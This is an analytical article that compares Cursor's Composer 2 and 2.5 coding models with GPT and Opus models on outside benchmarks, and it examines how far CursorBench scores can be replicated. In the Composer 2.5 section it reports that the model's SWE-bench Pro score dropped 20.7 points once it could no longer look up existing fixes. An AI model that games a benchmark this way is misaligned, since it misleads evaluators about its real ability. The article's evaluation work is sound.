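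| Model in Cursor CLI | Index 1.0 | Index 1.3 | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA | Cost per task (1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 medium | 57.8 | 46 | 37% | 73% | 28% | $2.01 |
| Opus 4.7 medium | 61.2 | 45 | 32% | 71% | 34% | $2.68 |
| Composer 2.5 | 62.9 | 38 | 16% | 67% | 31% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 medium | 52.2 | 37 | 17% | 65% | 28% | $1.55 |
| Composer 2 | 48.5 | 27 | 0% | 65% | 18% | $0.04 |

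On the outside test, GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 by 3.7 points on version 1.0 and 10 points on version 1.3, although it ran at medium effort. On CursorBench in March it led by 2.6 points, probably at high effort. GPT-5.4 scored higher on both tests, but the outside results suggest that Cursor's table made the gap look small. They also support the claim about cost, since Composer 2 cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-5.4 on version 1.0 and even less on version 1.3.

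Composer 2's 0% on DeepSWE is surprising, because GPT-5.4 solved 17% of the tasks in the same harness. Composer 2 had three attempts at each of the 113 tasks, so a score that rounds to zero means it succeeded at most once in 339 attempts. The tasks are long, and Composer 2 may have been unable to finish them, but a technical fault could also have caused a score this low. Artificial Analysis gives no explanation. The two models were level on Terminal-Bench, and GPT-5.4 was 10 points ahead on SWE-Atlas-QnA.

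In Cursor's March table, Composer 2 led Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 61.7 to 58.0, but Opus 4.6 scored higher in an outside test. Artificial Analysis also ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, at medium effort, and got 71%, 6 points more than Composer 2. A newer release of Claude Code or different limits on the machines could explain part of the difference.

Composer 2's index score fell by more than 21 points between the two versions, partly because SWE-Atlas-QnA began to require a completely correct answer. Composer 2's score on SWE-Atlas-QnA fell from 69% to 18%. Such a change is hard to see in CursorBench because Cursor publishes only the overall score.

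### Outside results for Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 scored much higher than Composer 2 on the first version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) attributes most of the gain to the hard SWE-bench Pro tasks, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. The Terminal-Bench score rose by only 2 points and the SWE-Atlas-QnA score by 3. Composer 2.5 ranked third among all the agents in the index.

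Programming ability may not account for all of the large gain. Cursor's audit later found that Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 20.7 points when the model could no longer look up existing fixes. Artificial Analysis didn't add checks for this kind of behavior until version 1.4, in August. When DeepSWE replaced the SWE-bench Pro tasks, Composer 2.5 fell from first to third of the five models in Cursor CLI. Still, it solved 16% of the DeepSWE tasks and Composer 2 solved none, so its programming ability probably did improve.

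*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an academic benchmark in which agents can also operate a graphical interface, gives a more favorable result. Composer 2.5 in Cursor passed 20.4% of the tasks, compared with 22.0% for Fable 5 and 13.2% for Opus 4.7, both in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 also passed 20.4% when it ran in Cursor, so the harness accounts for the whole difference between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 in this test. The costs listed for the three groups of tasks total $87 for Composer 2.5 and about $2,000 for Opus 4.7 in Cursor.

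### React Native Evals

React Native Evals tests how well models write mobile apps with React Native, a JavaScript framework. Callstack, a software company that helps develop the framework, made the benchmark. CodeSOTA's *React Native code generation* page, which collects results, lists Composer 2 first with 98.9%.

That score is weak evidence of how Composer 2 compares with its rivals. CodeSOTA labels it as a result for navigation, one of five categories, and only 14 of the benchmark's 71 tasks are in that category. The second row is also Composer 2, with 98.5%, so the list seems to mix results from several categories. The percentage is the share of listed requirements that a model's code meets, so a model could score 90% by meeting 9 of 10 requirements on every task without completing a single task. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to tell strong models apart.

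It isn't clear how the test was run, either. Callstack's *React Native Evals* describes a setup in which an open-source harness, OpenCode, runs both the model under test and a second model that judges the code. It doesn't mention Cursor. Callstack publishes its tasks and software, so a developer with access to a model can repeat the test, which isn't possible with CursorBench. Callstack's website advertises 142 evaluations, twice the number CodeSOTA gives, so scores may come from different sets of tasks.

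### Replication and republication

Epoch AI and LLMReference both republish CursorBench scores from Cursor's leaderboard. Neither ran the models, so their listings don't replicate the results and would repeat any mistake in Cursor's scores. LLMReference marks many of the scores "confirmed", but this means that the number matches the one on Cursor's page, and the site also describes the same scores as not independently reproducible.

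Artificial Analysis's Terminal-Bench result is the closest thing to a replication of any of Composer 2's three March scores. Artificial Analysis measured 64% in May and listed 65% in July, compared with Cursor's 61.7%, a difference of about two or three tasks that is well within the range of chance. It may not have used exactly the same tasks, since according to its changelog a later version covered "the full 89-task set". Its 65% for GPT-5.4 in Cursor CLI is also close to the 66.5% that Cursor reported, although the effort settings may have differed. Cursor's measurements on this benchmark therefore look sound when the model runs in Cursor's own harness.

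SWE-rebench measures a similar ability with different problems, so it is neither a replication nor a republication. Agreement between two such tests can be more convincing than an exact replication, since a flaw in one set of tasks is unlikely to appear in the other. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Composer 2 was 25.3 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench but 0.5 points behind on SWE-rebench, and differences in the tasks, the grading or the harnesses could explain the change.

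### Testing Composer 2 outside Cursor

Running both models in a neutral harness would remove one of those differences, but outsiders can't easily do that. Developers usually connect a model to a new harness through an API. Artificial Analysis reported in May that Composer 2.5 had no external API and was available only in Cursor's editor and command-line agent. Composer 2 seems to have had the same restriction, and both SWE-rebench and Artificial Analysis tested it through Cursor.

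Testers can instead run other models in Cursor's harness, as Artificial Analysis did with GPT-5.4. Every model then has the same tools, but Composer 2 was trained with those tools. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, so anyone can run it in any harness, but they would need Cursor's help to run Composer 2 in the same one.
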